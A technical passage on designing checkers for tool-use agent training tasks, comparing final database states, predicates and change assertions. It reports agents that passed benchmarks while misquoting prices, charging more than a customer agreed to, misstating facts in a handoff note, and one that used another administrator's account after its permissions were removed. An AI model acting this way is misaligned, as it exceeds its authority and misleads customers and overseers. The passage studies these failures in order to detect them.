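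For example, suppose there are 100 tasks, each with its own test, and five of the tests accept anything. The model writes a correct solution for 15% of the other 95 tasks, or about 14. It also passes all five lenient tests, so 19 tasks remain. The share of lenient tests has risen from 5% to 26%.

The failing cases catch tests that accept anything, because such tests also accept a wrong exchange. With the failing cases in place, the researcher found no false accepts in 50 attempts, which is too few to rule out a false-accept rate of several percent. The failing cases also cover only mistakes that the model generated.

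Many false rejects remained, mostly because the instructions were missing information. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order. The code filters can't detect this because the model-written solution already specifies which order to return. Zhou and colleagues also remove order numbers from the retail instructions so that the agent has to log in and look them up, and this step could also leave a request incomplete.

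### Tasks that cross several services

A reachable target state is harder to guarantee when a task uses several environments, because their data may conflict. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel with one address in the booking service and another in the navigation service. Each database is valid by itself, but an agent can't tell which address to use.

CrossEnv builds a graph for each environment. The nodes are types of things, such as people, cities and hotels, and the directed edges are the tools that relate them. It then joins the graphs wherever they share a type and samples a connected subgraph that spans at least two environments. A travel task might require the agent to reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time in the flight service and the address in the hotel service.

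The system then plans the initial data and the reference calls together and resolves conflicts between databases. Every record that a call needs must either exist at the start or come from an earlier call. Records that the agent should create must not exist at the start, or part of the task would already be complete.

After a successful reference run, CrossEnv writes the instruction and rules that check tool outputs and final states. It tests the rules on deliberately bad results, such as a run with a missing operation or an incorrect value. Finally, it resets everything and replays the reference calls.

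*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also combines environments, keeping 246 combinations of two to four domains. It gives each domain's tools and records separate names before linking the domains, so that two unrelated tools called "search", for instance, don't interfere with each other.

### How large and how difficult the datasets are

The published totals count different things, and a large dataset may contain short tasks.

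| Source | Environments | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Over 2,000 | Over 20,000 tasks | About 29 turns by the teacher model |
| Fei and colleagues | 544 | 1,697 tasks | 69 tool calls on average |
| Chae and colleagues | 149 websites | 7,400 tasks | Not reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 existing families and 191 generated domains | 30,395 successful trajectories | 6.3 tool calls on average |
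| Yu and colleagues | Built from 1,483 services and skill documents | 2,954 training tasks | 4.7 to 13.8 turns, depending on level |

Zeng and colleagues sort LOGIGEN's tasks into three levels of difficulty. The first level has direct commands with explicit details, and the second has choices such as finding the cheapest option. The third includes tasks where the user has false beliefs or the agent must try several fallback plans. The levels contain 51, 6,161 and 3,788 tasks, exactly 10,000 in total, although the dataset has over 20,000. The round total suggests that they rated a sample, but they don't say so. They state that more than 99% of tasks are above the first level, but the published counts cover at most half of the dataset.

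The other teams measure difficulty differently. Chae and colleagues use the number of actions, whether the task depends on stored state, and whether it requires a login. They rate 20.6% of their tasks as hard. Yu and colleagues use the number of services and business areas, and add conversation with a user at the highest level. In StateForge, harder tasks have longer chains of calls. Length is a rough measure because many of those calls only look things up. In one trajectory printed in the StateForge paper, the agent makes dozens of queries before it changes anything.

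### Testing a task before training on it

The simplest fault to test for is a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. The developer runs the checker on the initial state, which it should reject. Yuan and colleagues' generator prevents this fault by replacing any requested change that is already in place at the start. StateForge excludes workflows that make no net change to the state. Existing benchmarks can have the same fault. Zhou and colleagues dropped 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks because an agent that took no action passed them.

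Excluding every task that should leave the database unchanged also removes the tasks where an agent should refuse, such as a request for a forbidden refund. Agents need to handle these requests too. But a state check can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that gives up immediately, so refusal tasks also need a check on the conversation.

Part of a task can have this fault even if the whole doesn't. In StateForge's hotel example, one step is to remove an amenity from a hotel and then restore it. An agent that does both leaves the same list of amenities as an agent that does neither. Developers can test for this fault by repeating the reference run with one requested operation left out and confirming that the checker rejects the result. Yu and colleagues did this for a subset of 100 sampled CrossEnv tasks, and none of the incomplete runs received full credit. To expose the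 fault in the hotel example, the developer would have to leave out both the removal and the restoration, and the comparison of final states would still pass.

Finding unrequested changes in the target state requires the second half of StateForge's audit. A program can list every row that differs between the initial and target states, and a reviewer can look for the words in the request or the rule that justifies each difference. This would catch the extra cancelled flight in the hotel request and the row that LOGIGEN's Client leaves behind when it changes its decision.

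Missing information is harder to detect. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires every argument in the reference run to be traceable to the request, the initial data or an earlier result. The flight code in LOGIGEN's sample would probably fail this test. But "one of my latest orders" would pass because the order number is in the database, even though the request doesn't identify which order to choose.

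Another test is to give the finished request to a model that hasn't seen the solution. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) does this in RandomWorld, a system where the target is a value to return instead of a database state. RandomWorld has 73 basic data types, such as month names and hotel ratings. It builds chains of two to eight tool calls by matching one tool's output type to another's input type, and removes any call that doesn't contribute to the answer. A language model then writes the instruction without seeing the tools' outputs, so it can't give them away.

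A second model tries to solve each task, given only the necessary tools, in the right order, with examples of their inputs and outputs. If it still fails, the system discards the task, on the assumption that the instruction is missing something. About 60% of the candidates remained after this check and the removal of duplicates, and Sullivan and colleagues used 12,000 for training.

Yuan and colleagues also rerun some of their tasks from the written request, but they give the model a guide taken from the first run. With this help, a success shows that the request and the outcome are compatible, but not that an agent could work out the outcome from the request alone.

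CrossEnv's test is stricter, since the agent gets the instruction and the normal tools but no solution. The system keeps a task only if at least two of five attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of keeping the task is

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4.$$

A valid task has an 81% chance of passing the filter when the testing agent's success rate on it is $p=0.5$, but only a 26% chance when $p=0.2$. The filter therefore removes many broken tasks, but also most of the valid tasks that the testing agent finds very hard, and a stronger agent may learn most from those.

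Solving a task a few times doesn't prove that its target is the only good outcome. Two successful agents may both have picked the first hotel on a list when the second was just as suitable. If the options are in the database, the developer can count the records that satisfy the request. If two hotels qualify, the developer must either add a condition to the request, such as asking for the lower price, or make the checker accept both. Fei and colleagues add conditions and leave tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work.

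## Comparing the final state with the target

Two correct attempts at the same task rarely leave identical databases. One may create its booking a second later than the reference run did, or get record number 58 instead of 57. A checker therefore needs a rule for which differences matter. The usual approach is canonicalisation, which rewrites each state in a standard form, for example without record numbers, before comparing them. If $\phi$ is the function that does the rewriting, an attempt passes when

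$$\phi(s_{\text{final}})=\phi(s_{\text{target}}).$$

The checker can't detect differences in anything that $\phi$ removes, so if $\phi$ removes too much, attempts with real mistakes pass. If it removes too little, good attempts fail because their record numbers differ from the target's.

### Counting the rows that differ

LOGIGEN first strips each row of what Zeng and colleagues call technical keys, such as automatic IDs and timestamps. It then counts the rows that appear in only one of the two snapshots and adds up the counts over all tables $T$:

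$$\text{DIFF}(s_a,s_b)=\sum_{T}\big|\,\text{rows}(T,s_a)\,\triangle\,\text{rows}(T,s_b)\,\big|.$$

The symbol $\triangle$ stands for the symmetric difference, the items in exactly one of the two sets. An attempt passes only if $\text{DIFF}(s_{\text{final}},s_{\text{target}})=0$.

Suppose a staff member with a limit of 1,000 dollars asks for a 600-dollar economy flight and wants the purpose of the trip changed from "Sales visit" to "Client training". The target state has a new row for the booking and an updated row for the trip. Its distance from the initial state is 3. The new booking adds 1, and the update adds 2 because the old version of the row exists only in the initial state and the new version only in the target.

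| What the agent does | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Books the right flight only | 2 |
| Books the right flight but enters some other purpose | 2 |
| Books a wrong flight and corrects the purpose | 2 |
| Corrects the purpose only | 1 |
| Does both correctly but also books a hotel | 1 |
| Does both correctly | 0 |

The distance is a poor measure of harm. An unwanted hotel adds 1 whatever it costs, while failing to update a purpose adds 2. A row with one wrong field counts the same as a row with every field wrong. These flaws don't affect the pass rule, but they matter when developers turn the distance into a graded reward.

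Leaving timestamps out of the comparison requires some care. The travel policy describes three columns as simulation timestamps, which record the steps of booking, departure and cancellation. Ignoring the booking step is reasonable, because an agent that asks one more question may book a step later. But if the check ignored the departure step, an agent could still pass after booking the right flight code for the wrong day. Zeng and colleagues don't list the columns they ignore in this environment.

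The formula can also miss duplicate bookings. If an agent books the same flight twice at the same step, the two rows become identical once their IDs are removed. A set keeps only one copy of identical items, so if the code follows the formula literally, the double booking has distance 0 and passes. In a correct environment, the trip's stored booking count would reveal the duplicate, but the printed triggers don't raise that count when a booking is added.

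Comparing the rows as multisets, which track how many copies of each row there are, catches duplicates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark with 507 business cases, also compares the final database with a stored target, and it lists duplicate records among the errors this comparison catches.

### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant*, which documents a training environment for office tasks, lists recovery from mistakes as an advantage of comparing final states. Agents can recover when their tools can reverse the mistake. In LOGIGEN the tools often can't, because they let agents insert and update rows but not delete them.

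For example, a customer wants flight B for a trip that has no flights yet, but the agent books flight A by mistake. It then cancels A for a full refund and books B. The customer has the right flight and has lost no money, but the target contains one flight row and the agent's database contains two, a cancelled A and a pending B. The extra row makes the distance 1, so the attempt fails.

Nothing the agent does afterwards can help, because a trigger stops it from reactivating a cancelled booking and the target contains no cancelled row. If DIFF compares rows as multisets, the same holds for any surplus row. Let $n_T(s)$ be the number of rows in table $T$, counting identical rows separately. Without a delete tool, this number never falls during an attempt. Once the agent has created more rows in a table than the target contains,

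$$\text{DIFF}(s_{\text{final}},s_{\text{target}})\;\ge\; n_T(s_{\text{final}})-n_T(s_{\text{target}})\;\ge\;1.$$

The distance also depends on the order of the repair steps. If the agent books B before it cancels A, the cancellation makes the database recount the trip's active flights and store 1. The count stayed at 0 in the reference run, which only booked B. The trip's row therefore differs as well, and the distance rises to 3, although the customer has the same single flight.

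The only way for the agent to pass is to overwrite the mistaken booking. While flight A is still pending, no printed trigger stops the agent from replacing the booking's code and fare with those of flight B, which leaves exactly one row. This rewards the wrong habit, because an agent that quietly rewrites the booking passes while one that uses the policy's cancellation procedure fails. If the customer never wanted another flight, overwriting fails too, because the target has no row for the mistaken booking to match.

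A strict developer might accept the rejection, reasoning that a careful agent would have confirmed the flight first. Another option is to have $\phi$ remove any booking that the agent both created and cancelled for a full refund, but then an agent could book and cancel a dozen flights before settling on the right one and still pass.

### Comparing changes instead of rows

StateForge stores its data in nested Python containers, so Fei and colleagues compare paths instead of rows. A path is the address of a value, such as bookings → BKG002 → status. The checker finds the set of paths that changed between the initial state $S_0$ and the reference run's end state $S_g$, called $\mathcal{P}_x$. It then finds the paths that changed between $S_0$ and the attempt's end state $S_\tau$, called $\mathcal{P}_\tau$. The correct changes are

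$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}=\{\,p\in\mathcal{P}_x\cap\mathcal{P}_\tau : S_\tau[p]\text{ equals }S_g[p]\,\}.$$

The attempt passes if $\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}=\mathcal{P}_x$ and $\mathcal{P}_\tau$ contains no other paths, which means the agent made every target change correctly and left everything else as it was.

Each changed value counts as one path. An added or deleted record also counts as one path, as does a changed list, however many of its elements differ. The request to book a flight and correct the trip's purpose would therefore change two paths, compared with a distance of 3 in LOGIGEN.

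The checker compares values recursively. Two records are equal if they have the same fields and the contents of every field are equal. An added record with one extra field doesn't match, and a field set to null doesn't match a target in which that field has been removed. If an agent deletes a booking that it should have marked as cancelled, the checker records an unexpected change to the booking and a missing change to its status.

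Comparing the changes made by the two runs gives the same yes-or-no verdict as comparing their end states under the same rules, since both runs start from $S_0$. With the initial state, the checker can also count how many of the target changes an attempt made and identify which records are new, which it needs to know to handle generated identifiers.

#### Lists

StateForge compares lists as multisets, so order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. For two lists $A$ and $B$ of length $n$, let $c_{ij}$ be 0 if element $i$ of $A$ equals element $j$ of $B$, and 1 otherwise. The checker looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the fewest mismatches:

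$$C(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

The lists are equal if $C(A,B)=0$. Lists of different lengths are never equal. Order doesn't matter, so a hotel's amenities [Wi-Fi, pool] equal [pool, Wi-Fi]. [Wi-Fi, Wi-Fi, pool] and [Wi-Fi, pool, pool] have the same length and contain the same kinds of item, but they aren't equal because the best pairing still leaves one mismatch. The checker pairs elements instead of sorting them because the elements can themselves be records or lists.

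Ignoring list order works for amenities but not for a playlist or the stops on a route. If a user asks to move a song to the top of a playlist stored as a plain list, the checker finds no change after the move. Fei and colleagues therefore require the environment to encode order explicitly where it matters, for example by giving each song a position number.

### New records with different identifiers

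When a tool creates a record, the environment may give it an identifier that depends on the run. The reference run might create order ORD-51, while a correct attempt creates ORD-88. A literal comparison would report ORD-51 as missing and ORD-88 as unexpected.

StateForge matches two such records only if both are new since $S_0$ and are in the same container. It replaces each record's identifier, and any field in the record that repeats it, with a placeholder, then requires everything else to be equal. Each new record in the attempt can match only one in the target, so a duplicate order still counts as an unexpected change. Records that existed at the start keep their identifiers, as do new ones whose identifiers the task specifies, because for these records a different identifier means a different record.

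The method fails when one new record refers to another. Suppose the task also creates a payment with a field for the order's identifier. The two orders match, but the payment in the target still refers to ORD-51 and the one in the attempt refers to ORD-88. The checker replaces only the payment's own identifier, so the payments don't match and the checker rejects a correct attempt. Fei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that solving it would require mapping identifiers consistently across the whole schema.

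LOGIGEN has the same problem with approvals. Suppose a customer with a $1,000 limit wants two flights, one for $1,200 and one for $600. The reference run books the expensive flight first, as booking 7, and the automatic approval request refers to booking 7. An agent that books the cheap flight first gets the same two flights, but the expensive one is booking 8, and the approval request refers to booking 8.

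If the comparison keeps that reference, this correct attempt fails with a distance of 2. If it drops the reference along with the automatic IDs, the attempt passes, but so does a database in which the approval request belongs to the 600-dollar flight. Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether their comparison keeps the reference.

A better test is whether some one-to-one renaming $\sigma$ of the new identifiers makes the two states equal:

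$$\sigma(s_{\text{final}})=s_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ would swap 7 and 8 wherever they refer to a booking. The correct attempt would then match the target, and the one with the misplaced approval request would not. The renaming requires a list of the fields that refer to other records. LOGIGEN's table definitions and StateForge's schemas already include this information, so a program could probably do the renaming without a language model. It gets harder only when several new records are identical except for their links, because the program may have to try many pairings.

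NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation*, which documents the agent-training software NeMo Gym, describes a checker that replays the agent's calls in a fresh environment, replays the correct calls under the same conditions, and compares the results. Resetting the conditions removes some differences before the comparison, but bookings made in a different order can still receive different numbers.

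### Testing conditions instead of the whole state

All of these comparisons need a target state, which some systems never produce. Song and colleagues have a language model write EnvScaler's tasks directly from the initial data, without a reference run. The model breaks each task into a checklist and, for each item, writes a short function that takes the final state and returns true or false. Song and colleagues argue that these small functions are easier for a model to write correctly than one test of the whole task.

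With conditions $v_1,\dots,v_J$, a strict predicate check passes an attempt when

$$\prod_{j=1}^{J} v_j(s_{\text{final}})=1,$$

that is, when every condition is true. Yuan and colleagues use this rule for the domains that they generate, and some of their conditions can look at the trajectory as well as the final state. EnvScaler instead scores the share of conditions that are true.

Yuan and colleagues also train on existing software, where they do have an exploratory run to compare with. There they require both runs to end in the same state, ignoring timestamps, temporary identifiers and similar fields irrelevant to the task. So the choice between a full comparison and a list of conditions can depend as much on how a developer built the task as on what the user asked for.

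Predicates handle the cancelled flight well. They could require that the trip has exactly one active booking and that this booking is for flight B. The agent that cancelled A and booked B meets both conditions. Predicates can also accept several good outcomes, such as a booking at either of two suitable hotels.

Chae and colleagues use predicates for their recreated websites even though they write tasks with a single well-defined answer. In the apartment task from Columbus, Ohio, the answer must include the name "Reed-Hill Apartments". This condition usefully accepts any wording around the name, but it would also accept a list of every apartment in the city.

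#### Damage that the conditions don't cover

The main weakness of predicates is that they miss anything their author didn't think to test. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised side effects across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models. It found them in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. A check that covered only the goal would have accepted these successful runs despite their side effects.

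The tasks include ambiguous requests and deliberate traps, so the rate in routine work is probably lower. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the rate, which still averaged 8.4% in the traps with unambiguous requests.

A developer can add conditions that protect particular data. In one example from *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for reusable checkers, the agent must assign Plot B3 to someone without changing the plot's status. The status is "Active" in one starting state and "Dormant" in another, so a condition requiring "Active" would work only for the first. The reference checker instead compares the status before and after the attempt. Such checks need the initial state even though they have no complete target.

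*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office services, inspects the database after each run and can subtract points for unsafe changes. These penalties also depend on someone anticipating the harm, and an agent can damage a database in far more ways than a developer can list.

### Allowing choice while forbidding other changes

A checker can list the permitted changes and reject all others, so it doesn't have to list every possible harm. AppWorld is the early model for tests that allow different solutions but still detect unexpected changes, often called collateral damage. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) groups it with τ-bench, because both check the final database and the agent's final response instead of requiring a particular sequence of calls.

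*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, defines a rule of this kind. It computes the difference $\Delta$ between the initial and final states as a list of added, deleted and updated records. Each assertion describes one kind of change. It specifies the table, whether the record was added, deleted or updated, conditions on the fields, and the expected number of matching changes. Any change that matches no assertion counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task.

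If $\Delta_j$ is the set of changes that fit assertion $j$ and $n_j$ is the expected number, the two requirements are

$$|\Delta_j|=n_j\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta=\bigcup_j \Delta_j.$$

Suppose a customer would accept either of two flights, both under the approval limit. The assertion could require the agent to add exactly one pending booking to the trip, with one of the two flight codes. An agent that books either flight passes. An agent that books both fails because it added two bookings, and an agent that books a flight and a hotel fails because no assertion covers the hotel.

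Whole-state comparison is the special case in which the assertions fix every field of every changed record. Loosening the assertion on one field allows more than one value there and leaves the other checks unchanged. Loosening individual fields in this way is a better default than either a bare list of conditions or strict equality.

It does require the developer to also list changes the database makes automatically. If a flight costs 1,200 dollars, the database adds an approval request, and the checker treats that request as damage unless an assertion permits it. The cancelled flight also causes a problem again, because its leftover row is an unlisted addition.

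When a task involves few choices, a developer can keep exact comparison by storing several target states and passing any attempt that matches one of them. But the number of targets grows quickly with the number of choices. A task with three independent choices and four good options for each has $4^3=64$ correct end states, and writing three conditions, one for each choice, is much easier than storing all 64.

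### Text that the agent writes

Free text is hard to compare with every method described so far. In the flight example, the trip's purpose is a text field. If the target contains "Client training" and the agent enters "Training for a client", the distance is 2 and the attempt fails. Canonicalisation can remove extra spaces or differences in capital letters, but it can't make a paraphrase match the target.

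One solution is for the user to dictate the text. In the example in NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant*, the user gives an email's recipient, subject and whole body, so the checker can check that the stored email matches this text exactly. This makes the verdict reliable, but the agent no longer has to compose anything. For the trip, the user would have to give the exact words to enter.

Another approach is to check fewer details. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, uses assertions that tolerate differences in formatting, ordering and equivalent values. For free-form messages, it uses "weak assertions", which check only that the required action took place and leave the content to other checks. Requiring the message to contain certain words is a little stricter, but a message that contains "2pm" may say that the meeting is at 2pm or that it is no longer at 2pm.

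The table below matches common kinds of field and task with a comparison. It assumes that the target itself is correct.

| Field or task | Suitable comparison | Likely false accept | Likely false reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, statuses and quantities fixed by the request | Exact equality | Few | The same value in a different format |
| Calculated amounts of money | Equality after rounding to the smallest unit of currency | Errors smaller than the rounding | A different but permitted rounding rule |
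| Generated ID that no other record uses | Ignore the ID and match new records one to one | Duplicates, if the comparison uses sets | Few |
| Generated ID that other new records use | Rename IDs consistently in all records | Links to the wrong record, if the checker ignores references | Correct records with different IDs, if it compares references literally |
| Timestamp recorded by the system | Ignore it, or fix the clock | An action taken too late | Slower attempts, if the checker keeps the timestamp |
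| Date or time that the user requested | Equality after conversion to one format and time zone | Few | A time stored without its time zone |
| List whose order has no meaning | Multiset comparison | Few | Reordered items, if the checker compares positions |
| List whose order matters | Exact comparison of position numbers | Wrong order, if the checker uses multisets | Items that could go in either order |
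| Text dictated by the user | Equality after removing extra spaces | Few | A corrected typing error |
| Text composed by the agent | Check that the record exists and contains required facts; assess the wording separately | Misleading text with the right words in it | Most good attempts, if the checker requires equality |
| A few equally good choices | Several stored targets | A bad option stored by mistake | A good option that the developer missed |
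| Many equally good choices | Conditions on the requested changes, with all other changes forbidden | A poor choice that meets the stated conditions | Automatic changes that the developer didn't list |
| A booking made by mistake, then cancelled without cost | Ignore bookings created and cancelled in the same attempt | Needless bookings along the way | Every such recovery, if the checker compares all rows |

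## What a correct final state leaves unchecked

Even with the right target and sensible comparison rules, a state check can't distinguish between attempts that end with the same data. In the flight example, the database doesn't record the employee's "yes."

Several facts about an attempt are normally missing from the final state:

- what the agent told the user, such as a departure time or a refund rule
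- whether the user agreed to a change, and to what exactly
- which records the agent read, since a read tool that works properly changes nothing
- on whose authority the agent made a change
- any change that the agent later reversed

### Successes that contain violations

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measures how often agents break rules in attempts that a benchmark scores as successful. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, keeps the benchmark's verdict and adds conditions on how the agent behaved during the attempt.

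Three models released in 2025, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each of the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 was then the judge in most conditions. It received the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where any failure occurred.

Six conditions decide whether a success still counts. The table shows the percentage of all airline attempts, successful or not, that met each one.

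| Condition | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the rules | 84 | 77 | 36 |
| Policy faithfulness: its statements about the rules are true | 88 | 81 | 49 |
| Execution consistency: its claims about its actions match its tool calls | 93 | 96 | 79 |
| Data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other details it gives match the tool results | 99 | 91 | 45 |
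| Intent adherence: it respects the user's explicit preferences | 97 | 91 | 74 |
| Question fulfilment: it answers every direct question or explains why not | 96 | 92 | 99 |

Each condition $I_j$ is 1 if it holds throughout the attempt and 0 if the agent breaks it even once. If $U$ is the benchmark's verdict, the gated verdict is

$$U' = U\prod_{j=1}^{6} I_j,$$

so a single violation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues also tested for rude messages, exposed personal data and references to the wrong account, but all three models had perfect scores there.

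The next table gives success rates before and after gating. The middle column shows the share of successes that contained a violation, and the last two show the percentage of tasks in which all four attempts succeeded.

| Model and domain | Success (%) | Gated success (%) | Successes with a violation (%) | All four succeed (%) | All four succeed, gated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
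| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| Mistral, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on the benchmark's score but falls behind it when successes with violations are excluded.

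Another result is more encouraging for anyone who uses successful attempts as training data. GPT-5 had at least one success without a violation among its four attempts in 87% of retail tasks, compared with 92% when successes with violations also count. A filter that removed attempts with violations would still leave at least one GPT-5 success for most retail tasks. With Mistral as the source, it would leave any for only 36% of retail tasks and 22% of airline tasks.

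### What the violations look like

In one airline case, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. The Mistral agent quoted an extra cost of $69 without looking up the new fare. The customer agreed to pay $69 by gift card, but the upgrade took $209 from the card. The target state contained the same upgrade, paid for with the same card, so the attempt passed.

τ-bench can also check what the agent tells the user, but this task listed nothing that the agent had to say, so that check passed automatically. A longer list wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an agent can mention every required fact and still misquote a price.

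In two cases, Kimi offered to put a refund on a travel certificate, which the booking system doesn't allow. When the tool rejected the certificate, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking the customer. The refund method still matched the target, which specified a gift card in both cases. In one of them, Kimi also told the customer that a flight left at 5 pm, although the tool result gave 11 pm.

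GPT-5 handled a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. It looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but described her as a Gold member in its note to the human agent taking over. The note could lead the agent to grant compensation she wasn't entitled to. The benchmark required only the lookup and an unchanged database, so it didn't check the note.

An agent can also reach the correct final state without reading the right record. A customer asked Kimi to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of the customer's five reservations, but not the Philadelphia one. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one and transferred the customer to a human. Policy didn't allow the requested cancellation anyway, so the unchanged database matched the target.

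Some attempts passed by accident. A Mistral agent offered to upgrade three passengers to business class for a total of $1,197, which was the price for one passenger. The simulated user accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change. The attempt passed because the database was left unchanged.

GPT-5 also passed only because the conversation ended early, but it had followed the policy. It correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the customer a new booking, which was allowed. The simulated user accepted and immediately ended the conversation. If GPT-5 had had one more turn to make the booking, the attempt would have failed, because the target database state allowed no changes. The database check therefore contradicted the task's written assertions, which prohibited only changes to the original reservation.

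### How reliable the count is

The finding depends on an LLM judge, so Cao and colleagues checked its verdicts. For unnecessary and forbidden actions, they compared the agent's calls with the task's expected calls. This confirmed 60 of 67 unnecessary calls and 155 of 171 forbidden actions. For the other kinds of error, they read 150 randomly chosen judgements and agreed with 134, or 89.3%.

They also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124 of them. The confirmation rate ranged from 93.8% to 95.2% across models. Removing the seven false alarms barely changes the result. For example, GPT-5's share of airline successes with a violation falls from about 27% to 25%.

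But this check covered only the flagged successes, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own attempts as well as those of competing models, and it had the lowest violation rate. A second judge from another developer would help show whether GPT-5 scored its own attempts too leniently. A few of the confirmed violations weren't the agent's fault, because the simulated user had ended the conversation too early.

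A bigger problem is that the gate treats every violation as equally serious. An agent that understates a baggage allowance fails just like one that charges a customer $209 after the customer agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

In their breakdown of the airline cases, the 131 flagged successes contained 178 violations, 95 of which were false statements about policy or data. Another 50 were breaches of policy compliance, a category that includes improper offers and needless transfers to a human as well as changes made without proper consent. The headline range is therefore good evidence that final-state checks miss many violations, but it doesn't measure how often agents make forbidden transactions.

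### A recovery that used another person's account

StateForge includes training trajectories in which a controller, a program outside the agent, disturbs the environment and the agent has to recover. Fei and colleagues print one from their hotel environment. The user asks the agent to audit a customer's past searches, which includes removing a verified amenity from the top-ranked hotel in Amsterdam and then restoring it.

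Just before the removal, the controller takes administrator rights away from the account the agent is about to use, so the removal fails. The agent looks for other users and tries again under a moderator's account, which also lacks permission. It then finds an active administrator, repeats the removal under that account and restores the amenity. Afterwards, the controller gives the first account its rights back.

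The agent never has to prove who it is, because the tools take a user's ID as an ordinary argument and accept any ID with the right role. The paper nonetheless describes the agent as recovering successfully "with valid credentials".

The request authorised the change to the hotel. But as Fei and colleagues paraphrase it, it doesn't name an account for the agent to act under or permit the agent to borrow an administrator's. The agent also couldn't have known that the missing rights were a simulated fault. In a real company, someone might have removed them on purpose. It would have been safer for the agent to report the failure and ask who could approve the change.

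The problem comes partly from the environment. The tool requires the ID of a user with sufficient rights, and the agent picks an administrator's account by itself even in an undisturbed run of a similar request. Neither printed run establishes whom the agent is working for, so the problem starts before the controller intervenes.

In their ethics statement, Fei and colleagues acknowledge that matching state "does not establish that an action is authorized or safe in a real application", and they leave constraints on intermediate behaviour to future work. The caveat applies to training data as well as deployment, because StateForge turns each of the agent's turns in a selected trajectory into an SFT example. If the agent in a selected trajectory responds to a refusal by looking for an account with more permissions, the model learns to do the same.

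Before StateForge accepts a trajectory, it checks the final state and confirms that the record is complete, that it can be replayed, and that the interaction followed the required protocol. As described, none of the checks beyond the final state tests whether the agent was entitled to use an account. Recovery trajectories supply about a third of the SFT examples, but the one printed case isn't enough to tell how many involve permissions.

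### Changes that cancel out

The state check provides even less support for this recovery than it first appears to. Removing and restoring the amenity leaves no net change, so if $p$ is the path that stores the hotel's amenities,

$$S_g[p]=S_0[p]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\notin\mathcal{P}_x,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_x$ is the set of paths that the target requires the agent to change. Unless the environment logs the operation, the amenity is not part of the target at all.

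An agent that stopped at the first refusal and reported that refusal would leave the amenities in the same final state as the agent that borrowed an administrator's account. StateForge keeps the most efficient of the trajectories it accepts, so it could favour an agent that skips the removal and restoration.

If the agent removes the amenity but doesn't restore it, the check detects an unexpected change and the attempt fails, even though an agent that did neither would pass.

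A change that an agent later reverses can still do harm that a simulation with no other users doesn't reproduce. If an agent removes Wi-Fi from a hotel's listing on a live booking site and then restores it, a guest who searches for hotels with Wi-Fi in the meantime might not find that hotel. If an agent cancels a flight by mistake and tries to rebook it, another passenger may have taken the seat.

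### Recording consent and authority as state

One remedy is to store more of what happened in the database. An audit log that the agent can't edit would keep separate entries for the removal and the restoration, each with the account responsible. The final state would then differ from the target if an attempt skipped both operations or used the wrong account.

If the log also includes lookups and failed calls, two good attempts will rarely produce the same log. The developer would need to check that the log meets conditions, such as one removal followed by one restoration, both from an authorised account, instead of requiring every entry to match.

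Fei and colleagues also exclude a disturbance from StateForge if repairing it necessarily leaves an audit record that isn't in the target. That keeps the task solvable, but it excludes cases in which the log would show how the agent made the repair.

LOGIGEN already records one kind of authorization in its approvals table. But the agent fills in the approver's name, and the trigger that checks it can't verify that the person agreed. None of the tables that Zeng and colleagues print has a column for the identity check or the user's confirmation.

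As with a "verified" column for identity, something other than the agent would have to fill in a "confirmed" column. For example, the booking system could create a quote listing the flight, the amount and the payment method, and the customer could accept it with a button that the agent can't press. The database would then reject any charge that differed from the accepted quote.

This would have prevented both payment problems in the airline cases. The upgrade quote would have shown $209 whatever the agent had said, and switching to a gift card would have required a new quote. It would also work for manager approvals if managers had to approve requests from their own accounts.

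In training, a simulated customer would have to press the button, and it might accept whatever appears. The record would show that it accepted $209, but not whether a real customer would have understood the fare conditions.

### Checking the tool calls

A program can also inspect the trajectory without adding anything to the database, as some of Yuan and colleagues' conditions do. Such a condition could require the agent to open the correct reservation before transferring the customer, or fail any attempt that changes something under someone else's account. It could also count the removal and the restoration.

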